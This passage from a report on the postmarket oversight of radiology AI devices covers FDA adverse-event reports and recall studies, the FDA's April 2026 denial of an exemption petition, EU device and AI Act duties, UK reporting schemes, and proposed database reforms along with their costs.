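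A high number of reports is also a poor measure of danger. The Swedish maker of a radiation planning product filed more than 90 of the reports in Hardian Health's search, mostly about small issues that it resolved without a recall. The company that simulates blood flow in the heart regularly reviews its own results and reports possible false negatives. A hospital that avoided products with many reports might avoid the manufacturers that look hardest for mistakes.

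### What recalls add

The FDA uses "recall" for any correction or removal that addresses a violation of its rules, so a recall can be a software update that leaves the product in use. Class I recalls cover products with a reasonable chance of causing serious harm or death, while class III recalls cover products that are unlikely to harm anyone.

Researchers linked 60 (6.3 percent) of the 950 AI devices they studied to 182 recalls, according to Radiology Business' *AI-enabled devices lacking validation data prior to FDA clearance*. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common reason. Nearly half of the recalls came within a year of clearance. Devices whose makers had reported no validation to the FDA were almost twice as likely to be recalled. Public companies accounted for 91.8 percent of the recalls.

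Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices and found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8 percent), after a median of 458 days. The table shows recall rates for some of the groups they compared.

| Group | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical performance study reported | 505 | 2.6% |
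| No clinical performance study | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information on such a study missing | 180 | 7.2% |
| Stand-alone software | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |
| Radiology | 692 | 4.3% |
| All other specialties | 211 | 6.2% |

Devices with no clinical study were recalled three times as often as devices with one, but the groups differed in other ways. Ren and colleagues used a statistical model to adjust for these differences. For a typical radiology device that combines software and hardware and has no reported safety problems, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 3.7 percent with a clinical study and 4.9 percent without one. The uncertainty ranges for the two estimates overlap almost completely.

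Radiology devices had a lower raw recall rate than the other specialties combined, but their estimated recall hazard in the model was 1.52 times that of the comparison group. The 95 percent credible interval, which contains the true value with 95 percent probability if the model is right, runs from 0.84 to 5.20, so radiology devices could have a slightly lower risk or a much higher one. Ren and colleagues counted a factor as raising the risk if the probability that it did was at least 80 percent under the model. With more than 30 candidate factors, a rule this lenient can easily pick out a few by chance. The only clear result is that combining software with hardware multiplied the hazard by about 4.5 (1.92 to 10.66).

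Ren and colleagues also conclude that problems with how people used a device most often triggered recalls. Their data show only that recalled devices often had such problems on record, not that these problems caused the recalls. Some of the records came from safety notices in which manufacturers announce corrective action, so the notice and the recall may sometimes be the same event.

A recall depends on someone noticing a fault. Stand-alone software may have fewer recalls partly because it has no hardware to break and partly because its errors are harder to notice.

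### The FDA's refusal to exempt radiology AI

Review before a product goes on sale matters more because so little information comes back afterward. In October 2025 a petition asked the FDA to partly exempt two types of radiology software from this review: software that helps detect or diagnose disease, and triage software. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, the FDA received more than 45 comments and refused the request in a letter dated 1 April 2026.

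Judging by the proposals the FDA rejected, the petitioners argued that the agency had already cleared many similar products and that manufacturers would monitor new ones after release under their own plans. The argument has some force, because the 510(k) review only compares a product with an earlier one, and reviewers may learn little from a fifteenth bleed detector. A company that could skip the review could release improvements sooner.

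The FDA answered that the performance of these devices varies, that false results carry risks, and that monitoring after release has limits. Clearing one product doesn't show that the next one works. The evidence in this report favors the FDA. In the Swiss mammography study described earlier, one product performed very differently on two manufacturers' machines, and products from different companies can differ at least as much. The petition would also have relied on monitoring after release, but MAUDE contains almost no reports about these products.

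The FDA prefers to speed up changes through predetermined change control plans. In each plan, the manufacturer describes future modifications and how it will test them, and the agency reviews the plan in advance. This addresses the delay to updates, but the FDA must still review each new product.

### The European Union's rules

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation already covers AI that reads scans, and the AI Act will add duties for "high-risk" systems, which include most diagnostic imaging software.

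Under the Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers must report serious incidents to national authorities, a duty known as vigilance. They usually have 15 days, but only 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and 2 for a serious threat to public health. The regulation's definition of a serious incident suits AI better than the American one because it includes events that indirectly led, or might have led, to serious harm. An "incident" can also be a user's error caused by the design of the display, or inadequate information from the manufacturer, so a withheld result that looks like a negative one could qualify.

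Manufacturers must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could change the balance of benefit and risk. A rise in missed nodules after an update could count, even if no single miss would need reporting. But the manufacturer can detect such a rise only if hospitals report the misses to it. *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations*, a consensus statement from the European Society of Radiology, cites a survey in which only 29 percent of respondents who used AI considered themselves familiar with the device rules and surveillance after release.

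The regulation also leaves much of the technical detail open. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* finds no specific guidance on testing AI with data from outside hospitals and no standard set of performance measures. Manufacturers of similar products can therefore report accuracy in ways that a hospital can't compare.

The AI Act deals more directly with the reader. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Awareness is a modest goal, given the lack of trials on training readers to resist the bias.

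Article 26 requires "deployers", such as hospitals, to follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to competent and trained people, monitor the system, and suspend it and tell the provider if they have reason to think it presents a risk. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but many diagnostic errors take longer than that to come to light. In the previous section's invented case, the missed nodule was discovered after nine months, by which time a hospital could have deleted the log.

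Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, but largely without duplicating the device rules. For AI that is itself a medical device, the duty covers only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as discrimination against a group of patients. Providers still report deaths and injuries under the device vigilance rules.

None of these high-risk duties applies to imaging AI yet. They were due to start in August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, delayed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for medical devices, 2 August 2028. Hospitals could use the time to agree on common methods, because the Act gives little detail on some of its requirements. *Navigating uncharted waters* warns that providers of near-identical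 radiology products could identify different risks and choose different safeguards.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, so it regulates radiology AI mainly through medical device law. In Great Britain, stronger rules on surveillance after release took effect on 16 June 2025. They set the same basic 15-day deadline for reporting serious incidents as the EU. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

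Hospital staff can report problems to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) through its Yellow Card scheme. In draft guidance, the Royal College of Radiologists tells departments to report adverse incidents involving AI through Yellow Card or Datix, an incident system that many British hospitals use, whether or not the vendor is involved. The guidance defines an adverse incident as one that injured or almost injured someone, or that affected the diagnosis or treatment a person could receive. This definition avoids the American difficulty with "malfunction", because a missed tumor affects the diagnosis even if the software met its specification.

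The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* also advises each department to name a person who is responsible for monitoring and reports regularly to the clinical director. This professional guidance is not legally binding.

Less information is public in the UK than in the United States. The MHRA publishes manufacturers' safety notices, but not the individual reports behind them. In May 2025, the EU's central database, EUDAMED, still lacked its vigilance module. Ong, Kale and colleagues reviewed 20 regulatory databases from around the world that month for *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026). Most had no tag for AI, so the researchers had to begin with products they already knew and look for similar ones. A hospital checking whether others have had trouble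 with a product has to do the same search in each country.

### Proposed reforms and the work they would create

Researchers and consultants have suggested several ways to make the databases more useful. The last column lists the main obstacles to each.

| Proposal | What it would reveal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Software version and number of scans analysed (Sebin and Karaman Sebin) | How often problems occur, and whether an update started them | Vendors need counts from every hospital |
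| Quarterly updates on training data and conditions of use (Babic and colleagues) | Use on patients or scanners unlike those in testing | Someone must decide which changes are substantial |
| Accuracy by patient group (Babic and colleagues) | Drift and unequal performance | Hospitals must supply confirmed diagnoses |
| A report button linked to the regulator (Hardian Health) | More individual errors and near misses | Regulators must sort many more reports |
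| Clearance that expires without new evidence (the study of 950 devices) | Whether the product works in practice | Manufacturers must pay for further studies |

The most serious objection to all of these is the burden they would impose. If hospitals reported every missed bleed in the earlier calculation, they would file 1,500 reports a year on a single product, most of them about misses that a radiologist caught. Staff would have less time to read scans, and the few reports that revealed a new fault would be hard to find. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that regulators are short of money and staff, and that manufacturers may treat some of the data as commercial secrets. They suggest publishing a minimum set of information for every device, with a note wherever something has been withheld.

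Reporting totals would take much less work than filing individual reports. A manufacturer could send the regulator one table each quarter showing, for each version, how many scans it analysed, the share flagged, how many analyses failed and how many misses hospitals had confirmed. It would then need to file individual reports only for serious harm and new kinds of error. Hardian Health also suggests that hospitals too busy to report every error could report aggregate results from regular audits.

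Counting scans is probably the easiest of these reforms, because the software already logs each one. The EU already requires manufacturers of moderate- and high-risk devices to write periodic safety reports that include sales and, where practicable, how often people use the device. For most imaging software, however, these reports go to the private bodies that certify devices, and to authorities on request, so hospitals can't use them to compare products.

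Accuracy is much harder to report. A small hospital may need many months to notice a fall in sensitivity, so it would have little accuracy data to include in a quarterly report. Regulators could require accuracy figures from a sample of larger hospitals with good follow-up, and ask the rest only for counts and serious incidents. They would also have to publish how thoroughly each manufacturer looks for misses. Otherwise a company that checks 10,000 scans against later diagnoses will appear to have a worse product than a competitor that checks none.
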